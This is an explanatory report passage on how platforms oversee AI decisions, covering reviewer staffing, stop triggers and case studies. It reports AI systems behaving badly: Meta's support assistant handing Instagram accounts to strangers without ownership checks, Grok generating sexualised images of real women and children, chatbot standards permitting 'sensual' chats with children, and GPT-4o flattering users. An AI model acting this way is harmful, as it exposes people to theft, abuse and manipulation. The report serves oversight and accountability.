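The error rate also depends on the technique. Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* distinguishes programs that look for copies of material already identified from classifiers trained to recognise types of content. Programs that look for copies can repeat a human mistake. Meta keeps banks of images that reviewers have judged to break its rules, and its systems automatically remove each new copy. A reviewer once wrongly added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia, and the Oversight Board warns that such an error can spread to thousands or even millions of posts. Adding an image to the bank therefore deserves much more human attention than removing any single copy.

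### Four levels of review

These criteria lead to four levels of human review. Severity and reversibility determine how much a platform should want a person to decide first, and whether that is feasible depends on time and volume.

| Level | Suitable decisions | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval first | Severe, hard to reverse and able to wait | Permanently banning an established seller | Honest users wait in the queue |
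| Review after | Severe or urgent, but reversible | Hiding a suspected death threat, then checking it within an hour | Harm can occur before the review |
| Sampling | Minor, reversible and numerous | Removing spam comments | Most individual mistakes stand |
| Totals only | Too numerous and too small to judge separately | Ordering a feed | Nobody corrects an individual case |

The error rate can move a decision up or down a level. If a spam filter has averaged one mistake per 10,000 removals for a year, staff need to review only a small sample of its removals. When a platform starts using the same filter in a language where nobody has measured its error rate, staff should review each removal for the first few weeks. But a low error rate does not justify removing the person from severe decisions. If a system permanently bans 1,000 sellers a day and is right 99% of the time, it still bans ten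 sellers a day by mistake.

Within one type of decision, platforms usually sort posts by the classifier's score. They take no action on low-scoring posts, send middling ones to a person, and remove high-scoring ones without review. The Oversight Board has asked Meta to explain publicly where it sets these thresholds and says that Meta has not fully done so. The thresholds in effect determine how much human oversight there is, so setting them should not be left to the engineers who maintain the classifier. The samples that people review should also include high-scoring posts, to catch those the classifier scored wrongly.

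Sending a narrow group of cases to human review can add little work. After the Board raised the wrongful removal of breast cancer awareness posts, Meta added a classifier for health content on Instagram. Over 28 days in 2023, it sent 1,000 more of these posts to human review instead of removing them automatically. That is about 36 posts a day, which would take less than an hour to review at 90 seconds each.

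Every level also needs someone to watch the totals. In the last quarter of 2025, a bug briefly more than doubled the number of mistaken removals, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). A reviewer who restored one of these posts would have seen an ordinary mistake, because the sudden rise was visible only to someone comparing the day's figures with the usual ones.

### How many reviewers this takes

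As an illustration, suppose a platform's AI makes 1,000,000 decisions a day and the platform sends 10% of them to human reviewers. Each case takes 90 seconds, and a reviewer spends six hours a day on cases and the rest of the shift on breaks, training and meetings.

Six hours contain 21,600 seconds, so one reviewer can handle 21,600 ÷ 90 = 240 cases. The platform has 100,000 cases a day and therefore needs 100,000 ÷ 240, or about 417 reviewers. In general:

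reviewers = decisions per day × share reviewed × seconds per case ÷ working seconds per reviewer

The number of reviewers rises in direct proportion to both the share reviewed and the time allowed. This table shows how many the platform needs on each day, rounded up:

| Share sent to people | 30 seconds each | 90 seconds each | 5 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14 | 42 | 139 |
| 5% | 70 | 209 | 695 |
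| 10% | 139 | 417 | 1,389 |
| 100% | 1,389 | 4,167 | 13,889 |

A manager with 139 reviewers can therefore send them 10% of decisions for 30 seconds each or 1% for five minutes each. Sending 10% looks better in a report on the share of decisions that people review, but five minutes gives a reviewer time to read the rest of a conversation or look up a slang word. The manager can also combine the two, allowing 30 seconds for obvious spam and five minutes for a seller's ban.

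If the platform operates seven days a week and reviewers work five, it would need to employ about 584 reviewers to keep 417 on duty each day, before allowing for holidays and sickness. Having a second person review every case would double that number. Reviewers also can't always cover for one another, because a Polish speaker with an empty queue can't help with a backlog in Tamil.

Even 417 excellent reviewers would miss most of the mistakes if the platform chose their cases at random. Suppose all million decisions are removals and one in ten is wrong, the rate Meta reports for its own removals. The platform would then make 100,000 wrongful removals a day, and a random tenth of the cases would contain only about 10,000 of them. The reviewers can do better only if the platform sends them the cases where mistakes are most likely or do the most harm.

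Measuring the error rate takes far fewer people than correcting the errors. A random sample of 1,000 decisions can estimate an error rate of around 10% to within about two percentage points, and this precision is almost the same whether the platform makes a million decisions a day or a hundred million. At 90 seconds each, five reviewers could check this sample in a day. Separate estimates for 30 languages would take 30,000 decisions and 125 reviewers. Even if a platform can't afford to review every decision, it should still know how often its AI is wrong in each language.

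### Why people can oversee ranking only in aggregate

Ranking produces far too many decisions for people to review each one. Suppose that 10 million people open a video app ten times a day, and the program ranks 50 clips each time. That makes 5 billion placements a day. If each reviewer could check 240 placements a day, the app would need almost 21 million reviewers, about twice its number of users.

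More staff would not solve the problem, because a single placement, such as ranking a clip seventh instead of ninth, is rarely right or wrong. The harm usually comes from a pattern, for example when a teenager who watched one dieting video sees forty more that week, even though each might be acceptable on its own.

The account that threatened the journalist had more than 70,000 followers, apparently attracted through conspiracy theories and harassment of prominent people. Some Oversight Board members therefore asked whether the design of Meta's platforms rewards provocateurs. To answer that question, staff would have to compare how many people such accounts reach under different versions of the ranking program, rather than review individual posts. They could, for example, give a new version to a random group of users and leave the others with the old one.

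Overseeing ranking therefore means deciding in advance which totals to track and what values would require action. A video app might track how many views go to posts it later removes, how often teenagers see the same sensitive topic several times in a row, and whether musicians who sing in less widely spoken languages lose listeners after an update. The choice of total matters because each one measures only part of what ranking does. For example, Meta reports that the 20 most viewed web domains accounted for about 0.3% of views in Facebook's feed in the last quarter of 2025. This shows that no small group of websites dominates the feed, but not whether the feed promotes harassment.

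The exception is a decision to reduce one account's visibility, as in Danny Mekić's case against X. Staff can review such a decision like any other penalty.

### Instagram account recovery

Account recovery shows what can go wrong when a platform automates a decision that needed a stronger check. In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced the wide release of an AI support assistant that could reset passwords and change profile settings, and that typically replied in under five seconds. Meta had also begun offering it to people who could not log in, starting with selected cases in the US and Canada.

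There was a good reason to use AI here. People who lose their accounts often struggle to get help, and Meta's *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) claims that the success rate for recovering hacked accounts in the US and Canada had risen by more than 30% that year with AI's help. The increase is relative, so if 40 in 100 owners recovered their accounts before, at least 52 would now.

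In early June 2026, Meta confirmed that it had fixed a problem with its AI support assistant, which had given strangers control of other people's Instagram accounts. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Meta reveals over 20,000 Instagram accounts hacked and stolen*, puts the number of accounts at over 20,000. The assistant had not checked that the person asking for the change owned the account. According to Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers*, security researchers found that even accounts with two-factor authentication, which normally requires a second proof of identity, were vulnerable. Meta did not explain why the assistant lacked an ownership check.

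Under the five criteria, changing an account's contact details is a strong candidate for requiring a person's approval before the AI acts. A mistake is severe because it can give a thief control of the account, letting them read private messages and impersonate the owner. It is also only partly reversible, since Meta can return the account but the thief may already have read the messages. The decision can usually wait a few hours, and the delay will bother a locked-out owner much less than losing the account for good.

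The error rate is particularly hard to know here because attackers adapt. Suppose an assistant handles 999 of 1,000 test requests correctly. Thieves who discover the one it mishandles will repeat it thousands of times, so the error rate in real use could be much higher than one in 1,000. The platform can therefore learn little about how safe the assistant is from a good test result on ordinary customers.

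A service can require approval first without having an employee review every request. A service with 50,000 recovery requests a day would need 695 reviewers if each request took an employee five minutes. If 90% of owners can prove their identity through a phone number or device already linked to the account, software can safely handle their requests, and 70 reviewers can handle the other 5,000. The service could also notify the old address before any change takes effect, so that the real owner can object.

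As with Uber's second reviewer, an employee who had only the software's information might have approved the same requests. The platform first has to decide what evidence the change requires and prevent the assistant from acting without it.

Tracking how many email addresses were changed, and how many owners complained soon afterwards, would have been a useful second defence. Engadget cites a report by 404 Media that people had been discussing the weakness on the messaging app Telegram since March, well before Meta announced the fix. An unusual rise in either number during those months might have alerted staff. Meta's March post describes a different AI system that stopped an account takeover by detecting a login from a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile. Human reviewers might have missed this combination because each change looked harmless on its own.

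### Meta's replacement of reviewers with language models

Meta is also giving much of its reviewers' work to large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots. It announced in the March post that it would introduce more advanced AI for moderation "over the next few years" and rely less on outside vendors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of the vendors that supply its moderators.

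According to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, the Financial Times reported that language models had already replaced half of all requests for human review at Meta. The company planned for them to handle nine in ten tasks for certain types of content by the end of 2026. Sources told the newspaper that the savings, which could reach billions of dollars, would help pay for Meta's investments in AI. Meta denies that this is the motive.

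The headline of Hutchinson (2026), *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, describes the plan as a cut in staff, but automating 90% of review tasks need not remove 90% of the work. Suppose people used to review 100 cases at 90 seconds each, and the ten cases left for them are hard ones that take five minutes each. The remaining work is a third of the original, so the company would need a third of the reviewers, not a tenth. If it cut 90% of them anyway, the remaining reviewers would have to rush the cases that most needed their judgment.

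#### The case for replacement

The main argument for replacing human reviewers with AI is accuracy. Meta claims that in its latest tests the new systems made on average 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more actual violations. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) reports that a system for detecting adult sexual solicitation found more than twice as many violations as people did, with over 60% fewer mistakes, and that another system stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. Meta promises to let AI take the lead only where it has outperformed existing methods in every test, including comparisons with its most experienced reviewers.

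Human review also doesn't guarantee a correct decision. The Oversight Board describes a video of men in Nigeria who had been beaten for allegedly being gay. Meta left it up after three moderators reviewed it, even though it broke four of Meta's rules and exposed the men's identities. An outside report that Meta commissioned found that its moderation during the May 2021 conflict between Israel and the Palestinians appeared to have harmed Palestinian users' freedom of expression, partly because too few staff had the right language skills and moderators had poor guidance. Meta says the new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before.

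A single model can also apply a rule more consistently than thousands of moderators, who may disagree about the same post. Automation can also spare people from watching videos of murder or child abuse all day, which can damage their mental health. This is a serious argument for using AI even where it is no more accurate than people. But a model that misunderstands a word will make the same mistake everywhere, rather than in one moderator's queue.

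#### The case against replacement

Employees who spoke to the Guardian in November 2026 described a much less successful change. In *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, Harrison Dupré (2026) reports their view that the AI often misses nuance, especially outside English, and removes posts that should stay up. Some teams had only about half their former staff. One employee tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed. Users have even less chance of reaching someone who can help. Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) adds that, according to the employees, each fault affects more users because the AI works much faster than people.

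These accounts come from anonymous employees who may fear for their own jobs, and nobody can calculate an error rate from them. But they match earlier criticism from inside the company. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* cites an insider who told the Financial Times that the models still removed or hid harmless posts and that oversight was too limited for such a rapid change. Meta has misjudged AI's readiness before. The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%*, a summary of a Reuters investigation, reports that in the first half of 2026 Meta planned to cut many of its teams by up to 60% and give much of their work to AI agents, but abandoned the most aggressive part when the technology fell short of expectations. That plan covered employees in general, so it is only indirect evidence about moderation.

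Outside counts are consistent with this but are weak evidence. Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors digital censorship, documented 514 incidents on Meta's platforms in the first six months of 2026, compared with 210 in all of 2025. Infobae points out that these are only the cases one organisation could document, and that they do not show that each decision was wrong or that AI caused it. More people may also have reported incidents to the group because it had become better known.

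The digital rights group EFF concludes that automation should help human moderators, not replace them. It would have AI flag and prioritize posts, while people interpret context and handle sensitive cases. This is sensible for difficult posts but would be an expensive way to remove millions of identical spam comments.

#### What would settle the question

Meta's 13% figure cannot settle the dispute, even if it is correct. Infobae notes that the available accounts do not describe how Meta ran the tests, what it counted as a mistake or which languages it included, and that nobody has independently verified the result. Meta and its employees could also both be right, because total mistakes can fall while some users fare worse. Suppose human reviewers make 1,000 mistakes, 800 in widely spoken languages and 200 in smaller ones. If AI makes 600 and 270 on the same posts, the total falls by 13%,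 but mistakes in the smaller languages rise by 35%.

The number of decisions also matters, because the harm to users depends on how many posts are wrongly removed in total. If AI makes 13% fewer mistakes per decision but the platform uses it to make 50% more decisions, total mistakes rise by about 30%.

The model may also have changed. The Financial Times reported that Meta had used Google's Gemini for moderation and recently told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. Test results for one model do not carry over to the other, and Meta did not name the model it had tested in its statement to the Guardian.

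A useful comparison would give the same random set of posts to the AI and to ordinary reviewers, and have experts judge the decisions without knowing which came from the AI. It would report wrongful removals and missed violations separately, for each language and type of rule. It should also test people and AI working together, because if they make different mistakes, the combination could be better than either. Replacing the people would lose this advantage even if the AI is more accurate on its own. If the AI does replace reviewers, someone would have to repeat the comparison afterward, because users invent new slang and scammers learn what the system misses. It would also help to know how long a user with a wrongly disabled account waits to reach a person who can restore it.

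The Oversight Board considers automated moderation essential at the scale of social media, but warns that it removes legitimate posts whose context a capable person would understand. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues), the Board's co-chairs welcome the possible benefits of Meta's plan, including fewer wrongful removals and less exposure of moderators to horrific material. They ask Meta to publish its test results, show how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones, and accept independent oversight whether people or machines moderate. The Board also says that when platforms disable accounts, they should disclose the role of automation and prioritize human review in borderline cases.

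On the evidence so far, replacing human reviewers with AI is easiest to defend for scams, spam and copies of known material, where there are many similar cases and Meta reports large gains. It is hardest to defend for permanent account bans. Meta promises that people will make the final decision when a user appeals a ban, but that review comes after the ban and helps only users who manage to appeal. Under the Integrity Institute's recommendation, a person would review the case before the ban. The platform could staff these reviews with people who no longer have to remove spam because AI does it.

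## Setting limits on an AI feature, testing it and stopping it

Most of a platform's AI decisions take effect without anyone's approval, so staff have to decide beforehand what the AI may do. For each new feature, they write down its limits, name the people who may change them, assess the risks before launch, set the thresholds for stopping the feature, and give a named person the power to stop it. These steps depend on one another. For example, a team that monitors complaints closely but hasn't agreed how many should trigger a stop will probably spend the first day of a crisis arguing about the number.

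### What usable limits contain

Suppose a social network plans to let users edit photographs by typing an instruction, such as "make the sky pink". A policy that the tool must be "safe and respectful" gives engineers nothing to test, and two reviewers could disagree in good faith about whether adding a swimsuit breaks it. Usable limits are specific enough for both reviewers to reach the same answer:

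| Part | Example for the photo editor |
|---|---|
| Prohibited outputs | Nudity, underwear or sexual poses in an edited photograph of a real person |
| Actions needing approval | The tool may publish an edit only after the user confirms it |
| Age rules | No changes to the clothes or body of anyone who might be under 18 |
| Exceptions | Verified clothing shops may show their own adult models in swimwear |
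| Version history | Version 1.3, 4 May: added the exception for shops; who approved it and why |

The age rule protects the person in the photograph, who may not be the user. A second age rule might cover who can use the tool. The approval rule matters more when the AI can change an account, as the theft of Instagram accounts through Meta's support assistant showed.

Exceptions need the most attention because people will try to qualify for them. Someone who wants to use the feature to undress a classmate in a photo may claim to run a clothing shop. If complaints suddenly rise, staff can check the version history to see whether a rule changed that week.

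The platform should also name who may change the limits. The team building the feature can propose changes, but it has an interest in launching quickly, so someone outside the team should approve any change that loosens a limit. Tightening a limit can be easier. For example, a child-safety specialist who discovers a dangerous gap on a Sunday should be able to close it alone and explain the change on Monday.

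### Meta's rules for its chatbots

Detailed written limits approved by senior staff can still permit harm. In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which defined what staff and contractors should accept from the company's chatbots when building and training them. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the document, according to the Reuters text in Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. The standards allowed a chatbot to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child.

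The standards set limits in the wrong places. They allowed a chatbot to compliment a child's body, but not to present a child under 13 as sexually desirable. *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* notes that a chatbot also could not describe sexual actions to a child during a role play. The standards prohibited hate speech but made an exception for statements that demean people because of characteristics such as race, so a chatbot could write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people.

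Many of these rules were quite usable as instructions. For requests for sexualised pictures of the singer Taylor Swift, the document listed which to refuse outright, and suggested answering another with a picture of her holding an enormous fish. It also showed an acceptable image next to an unacceptable one. A contractor could apply such a rule consistently, but if the rule is bad, applying it consistently does more harm.

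Meta spokesman Andy Stone told Reuters that the examples about children were wrong and inconsistent with the company's policies, which prohibit content that sexualises children. Meta removed the examples after Reuters asked about them. Stone acknowledged that enforcement had been inconsistent, and Meta declined to share the revised document. The Decoder (2025) reported that Meta later blocked its chatbots from discussing self-harm and romance with teenagers.

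If Stone is right, the people training the chatbots had two contradictory sets of rules, and the set with worked examples was easier to follow. A platform should therefore state which document takes precedence and check each example in the detailed document against the general policy. It is not known how the passages were approved. Perhaps each department looked for problems in its own field, such as legal liability, and nobody was responsible for children's safety. Giving one child-safety specialist a veto over the age rules would address this better than adding another department to the approval process.

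A platform also can't reuse its moderation rules unchanged for a chatbot. Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor, told Reuters that allowing a user to post troubling content is different from producing it. A platform may leave an offensive opinion up to protect the user's freedom of speech, but that reason is much weaker when the company's own program wrote it.

### Published and internal rules

The public learned of Meta's standards only because Reuters obtained a copy. Some developers publish their rules. OpenAI's Model Spec, first released in 2024, describes how its models should behave and whose instructions they should follow when OpenAI, the user and a business using the model want different things. OpenAI keeps earlier versions online, so anyone can see what has changed. Anthropic rewrote the constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. The document mostly explains values and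 the reasons for them, but it also lists a few things Claude must never do, including producing sexual material about children.

Publishing the rules lets a user who gets a disturbing answer check whether the model broke a rule or followed one. But a company may also give more detailed instructions to the people who train and grade its models, and the worst passages in Meta's standards were examples in such instructions. A company can therefore make a general promise to protect children while its instructions contain a harmful example that outsiders never see.

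Willison (2025), a software developer, understood why Meta kept its document confidential but found it frustrating, because such documents are among the best descriptions of how these systems can be expected to behave. Platforms have good reason to keep some details secret, such as the exact words a filter blocks, because abusers would use other words instead. But that doesn't justify withholding the age rules or the exceptions.

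### Assessing the risks before launch

Written limits cover only the harms their writers foresaw. A risk assessment should reveal others. Article 34 of the DSA requires the largest services to assess their systemic risks at least once a year, including the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health and minors. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks they find.

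They must also assess these risks before they launch any function likely to have a critical impact on them. The law does not define "critical", so the company makes the first judgment. A tool that lets anyone alter photographs of strangers and publish the results would almost certainly qualify. When a company decides that a feature falls below the threshold, it should record why, so that independent auditors can examine the decision.

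An assessment has to estimate how likely each harm is and how severe it would be. On 3 December 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had not properly estimated either for scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, according to The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of failing to curb scam ads under digital rules* (2026). The duty also covers ranking, and the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, another preliminary finding, concerns the "rabbit hole effect" of the app's recommendations.

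Testing can help estimate how likely a harm is. For the photo editor, testers would try the requests an abuser might make, including euphemisms, other languages and a series of small edits that each look harmless. Suppose they make 1,000 attempts and get no prohibited image. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^1,000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%. The test therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 0.3%.

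If users make 500,000 similar requests a day, the feature could still produce as many as 1,500 prohibited images a day even after a test with no failures. Lowering that upper limit to 15 would take about 100,000 attempts without a failure. Few teams will run that many by hand, so teams need software to generate the attempts, and they need to keep checking the feature after launch.

### Meta's automated risk reviews

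In May 2025 the US broadcaster NPR, citing internal documents, reported that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments for new products and features. Human reviewers had previously examined how a change might affect privacy, harm minors or spread false content. Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually receives an instant decision from an AI system, which lists the risks and the conditions for launch. The team then checks for itself that it has met those conditions.

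Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people would still handle novel and complex issues, and that it audited the automated decisions. But the documents NPR had seen showed that Meta was also considering automation for sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. A former Meta executive told NPR that launching more products faster with less scrutiny would increase risks.

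Automation makes sense for a font change, and it could leave specialists more time for difficult features. Whether it is safe depends on how the company identifies low-risk changes. The people answering the questionnaire want to launch their product, and they may overlook a danger they have never studied. Suppose Meta automates 900 of 1,000 reviews and wrongly treats 2% of these as low-risk. Eighteen risky features would then launch without a specialist's review. Specialists could estimate the real number by assessing a random sample of automatically reviewed features without seeing the AI's decisions.

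### Grok's edited images on X

The chatbot Grok, developed by Elon Musk's company xAI, has been part of X since 2024 (SCL, *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems*, 2026). *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that in late 2025 and early 2026, users could have Grok alter photographs of real people by typing a simple request. They used it to create images of children undressed and in sexualised positions. They also targeted adults, including Sweden's deputy prime minister, whom one fake image showed in a bikini.

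The flood of images began on 31 December, after Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini, according to The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok*. X did not restrict the feature until 8 January.

#### Estimates of the harm

Grok generated over 4.4 million images in a week, according to Deseret News (2026). The Decoder, citing the New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit watchdog, reports at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. The CCDH itself estimated three million sexualised images of women and children within days (LexisNexis, 2026). Vergnolle, linking to the CCDH's research, writes that at least 23,000 images were child sexual abuse material.

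The images of children are far too few to explain the gap between 1.8 million and three million. The two counts probably cover different days or define "sexualised" differently. Neither is a count of illegal images, because someone looking only at a picture often can't tell whether the person in it is real or consented. But even if the true number were half the lower estimate, Grok would have produced about 100,000 sexualised images of women a day.

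#### The restrictions

By mid-January X had limited image generation to paying subscribers, restricted edits of real people in revealing clothing, and blocked some functions in countries where the content is illegal, according to City AM's *Liz Kendall welcomes X’s Grok changes as Ofcom probe continues*. *UK regulator says its X deepfake probe will continue* (Muvija M, 2026) reported that the limits on image editing applied to all Grok users.

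A paywall may make abusers easier to identify, but it does not change what the tool will produce for them. Sigmalive's *Έρευνα στα συστήματα συστάσεων Grok και X βάσει του DSA* (in Greek) reports that a Commission spokesman said restricting functions to subscribers changed nothing, because child abuse material was not a "premium" privilege.

The other restrictions also left gaps. Reuters found that Grok still generated sexualised images of people, even when users said explicitly that the subjects had not consented, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*. By October xAI, which had been renamed SpaceXAI, had also restricted the separate Grok service, stopping users in the UK from generating or viewing pornographic content there and barring its companion chatbots from sexually explicit conversations.

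#### The investigations

The European Commission asked X about Grok in September 2025, partly because of antisemitic posts by the chatbot, IT-Online reports. On 26 January 2026, the Commission opened a formal investigation. Its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists two main questions: whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions, and whether X sent the Commission a risk assessment before launching functions with a critical impact.

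Deseret News reported that X had pledged to stop Grok from generating sexualised content and to penalise users for illegal or nonconsensual images, in line with its safety policies. The Commission said that opening the case did not prejudge its outcome.

On 3 December 2026, more than ten months later, Vergnolle still described the outcome as pending. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, but for deceptive design, poor advertising transparency and inadequate data access for researchers. Fines under the DSA are rare. The Commission has made 20 preliminary findings of a breach and fined three companies, according to inSüdthüringen's German-language *Soziale Medien*.

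The UK regulator Ofcom opened its own investigation on 12 January 2026, and by October it had gathered its evidence and was deciding whether X had complied with the law. Ofcom cannot investigate xAI or fully examine images that people make with standalone chatbots, according to MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI* (2026).

#### Grok's absence from X's risk reports

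Vergnolle found that none of the three annual risk reports X had produced under the DSA mentioned or assessed Grok as a potential risk. After examining the legal and technical links between X and Grok, Vergnolle concluded that X should have included Grok because each of its three variants is either part of X or a related system. X might argue that a chatbot from another company lies outside its service, and the Commission has not yet ruled on this point.

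One of the reports did cover child sexual abuse material. It called the field "highly adversarial" but rated the risk as low because X considered its controls adequate. According to Vergnolle, the reports treated the protection of minors mainly as a matter of checking ages and controlling children's access to X. This approach would miss a child who has never used X but whose photograph an adult uploads.

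Vergnolle also cites a report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. By an outside estimate, Grok had 83.5 million monthly users late that year. A better risk assessment would have required X to write down, before launch, what would stop a user from undressing a stranger in an image, though it would not by itself have given such a small team the time to test the feature thoroughly.

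### The EU ban on "nudification" tools

The scandal helped bring about a new ban in the AI Act. Since 2 December 2026, companies may not sell or provide AI systems in the EU that generate nonconsensual sexual or intimate content or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers realistic images, video and audio that show identifiable people naked or in sexual acts without their consent, as Ta Nea's *Εφαρμογές «γυμνοποίησης»* (2026, in Greek) explains. It also applies to anyone who uses an AI system for these purposes.

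A general image tool remains legal if it has adequate technical safeguards, such as safe prompt design and abuse detection (Kitson, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026). The photo editor's developers would therefore have to show that its safeguards work, so they should keep their test results. What counts as adequate is still uncertain. The Commission has published draft guidelines and is taking comments until 8 January 2027 (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026). Fines can reach €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide turnover.

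On the first day, the Commission also used the DSA to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they keep such apps from spreading. Nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible that day, according to a German think tank cited in UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed the authorities responsible for enforcing the AI Act.

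Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed another rule when it could have enforced the DSA more vigorously. She may be right about X, which the DSA already required to assess and reduce these risks. But a small company that runs an undressing website has no such duty, and the ban covers it too.

### Choosing the figures that trigger a stop

After launch, staff have to notice when a feature exceeds its limits. In Grok's case, a very small sample of images would have revealed the problem. If 1.8 million of 4.4 million images were sexualised pictures of women, a random sample of 100 would have contained about 41. If 23,000 showed child sexual abuse, a random sample of 1,000 would have contained about five, and the chance of finding none would have been about half a percent. The totals cover slightly different periods, but no plausible correction would have kept a reviewer from finding the problem.

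A trigger is harder to set when prohibited outputs are rare. Suppose the photo editor normally produces one prohibited image in every 1,000 edits, and staff check 1,000 random edits each day. They will find one on average, but sometimes two or three by chance. The next table shows how three possible triggers would perform:

| Stop if staff find at least | Chance of a false alarm on a normal day | Chance of noticing a tenfold rise on the first day |
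|---|---|---|
| 2 images | 26% | Over 99% |
| 5 images | 0.4% | 97% |
| 10 images | Almost zero | 54% |

With a trigger of two, staff would stop the feature needlessly about every four days and would soon start ignoring the alarm. With a trigger of ten, they would miss nearly half of all serious failures on the first day. Five is a sensible compromise for this feature, although the best number depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

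For the most severe harms, one confirmed case should be enough to stop the type of edit involved. If the photo editor has sexualised a picture of a child, the platform should switch off all edits of people until it knows why. Other edits, such as changing the colour of the sky, can stay on.

Counting prohibited outputs misses some failures. Complaints or a sudden change in how people use the feature can reveal them. The opinions of experienced testers are also evidence, but product teams easily dismiss them because they are not expressed as numbers.

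### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

OpenAI faced this problem in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI described the incident in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

Before the launch, some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. OpenAI had no evaluation that measured flattery. It chose to launch because of the favourable results and later called this the wrong decision.

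The measurements were misleading because people often enjoy flattery, so a trial that measured whether users liked the result was likely to reward the fault that the testers had sensed. OpenAI had also added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it thought this had weakened the signals that kept flattery in check. OpenAI's published Model Spec already included a rule against flattering users, but nobody had turned it into a launch test.

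OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April and by Sunday had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Users had the flattering model for several days, but the reversal was fast for a service of that size. OpenAI could reverse the release because it had kept a working earlier version.

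OpenAI promised to let such concerns block future launches, even without a precise measurement. But it would release few updates if every vague concern could stop one. A short delay would have been a better response to the testers' warning. In a day or two, the team could have written a hundred conversations in which a user proposes something foolish, such as stopping a prescribed medicine, and compared how often the old and new versions agreed.

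### Who can stop the feature

A trigger is useful only if someone will act on it. The platform should name a person who can switch the feature off without asking permission, and a deputy for every hour that person is away. The surge in Grok's images began on New Year's Eve, when many offices are nearly empty. At the lower estimate of 1.8 million images in nine days, each day of delay added about 200,000 images.

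The person who can stop the feature should not report to its head, whose success depends on keeping it running. Even then, stopping it takes courage. An employee at X who wanted to switch off image editing in the first days of January would have had to disable something the company's owner had just publicly enjoyed. Written triggers for stopping a feature help because the employee can point to a number that management agreed to in advance. The company should also promise not to punish a stop made in good faith, even one that proves unnecessary.

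A platform should build partial stops as well as a complete one. If staff can block edits of people, restore last week's version or close the feature in one country, they are more likely to act early than if their only option is to shut down the whole service. They also need to practise using these stops, because an engineer who first tries one during an emergency may discover that it no longer works or that it also disables the login page.

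Restarting an AI feature should take longer than stopping it. One person can stop the photo editor in a minute. Before it returns, someone outside the product team should confirm that the developers have found the cause, added the failed requests to the tests and rerun them. Otherwise, the team may block only the phrase reported in the news and restart a tool that still accepts its synonyms.

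## Making reviewers able to catch the AI's errors

A written trigger can stop a feature that has gone badly wrong, but reviewers have to catch the AI's everyday mistakes, such as removing a joke as a threat. They see these mistakes one at a time, among many correct decisions. Experiments in medicine, hiring and moderation suggest that people often miss such mistakes and sometimes reverse decisions that were right. A platform therefore can't assume that human review improves its decisions. It has to give reviewers what they need to catch errors, then measure whether they do more good than harm.

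### What a reviewer needs

Suppose a classifier removes the comment "you're dead tomorrow", which a man wrote to a friend before a chess match. To restore it, a reviewer needs information, time, competence, authority and motivation. The EDPS and Gaube et al. discuss similar conditions. A reviewer working through a moderation queue can lack all five.

The reviewer lacks information if the screen shows the comment and the classifier's score but not the surrounding conversation. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between having information, noticing it, and interpreting it correctly. A link to the conversation makes the information available, but a busy reviewer may overlook the link or read the friends' earlier insults as further evidence of hostility.

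Outsourced moderators often have only seconds for each case. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which participants had 20 minutes to check how an AI had graded 82 test answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Some cases also need more time than others. The EDPS points out that confirming that a picture shows someone driving is much quicker than judging whether it shows a traffic offence. A single time target based on the average case therefore leaves too little time for cases that need judgment.

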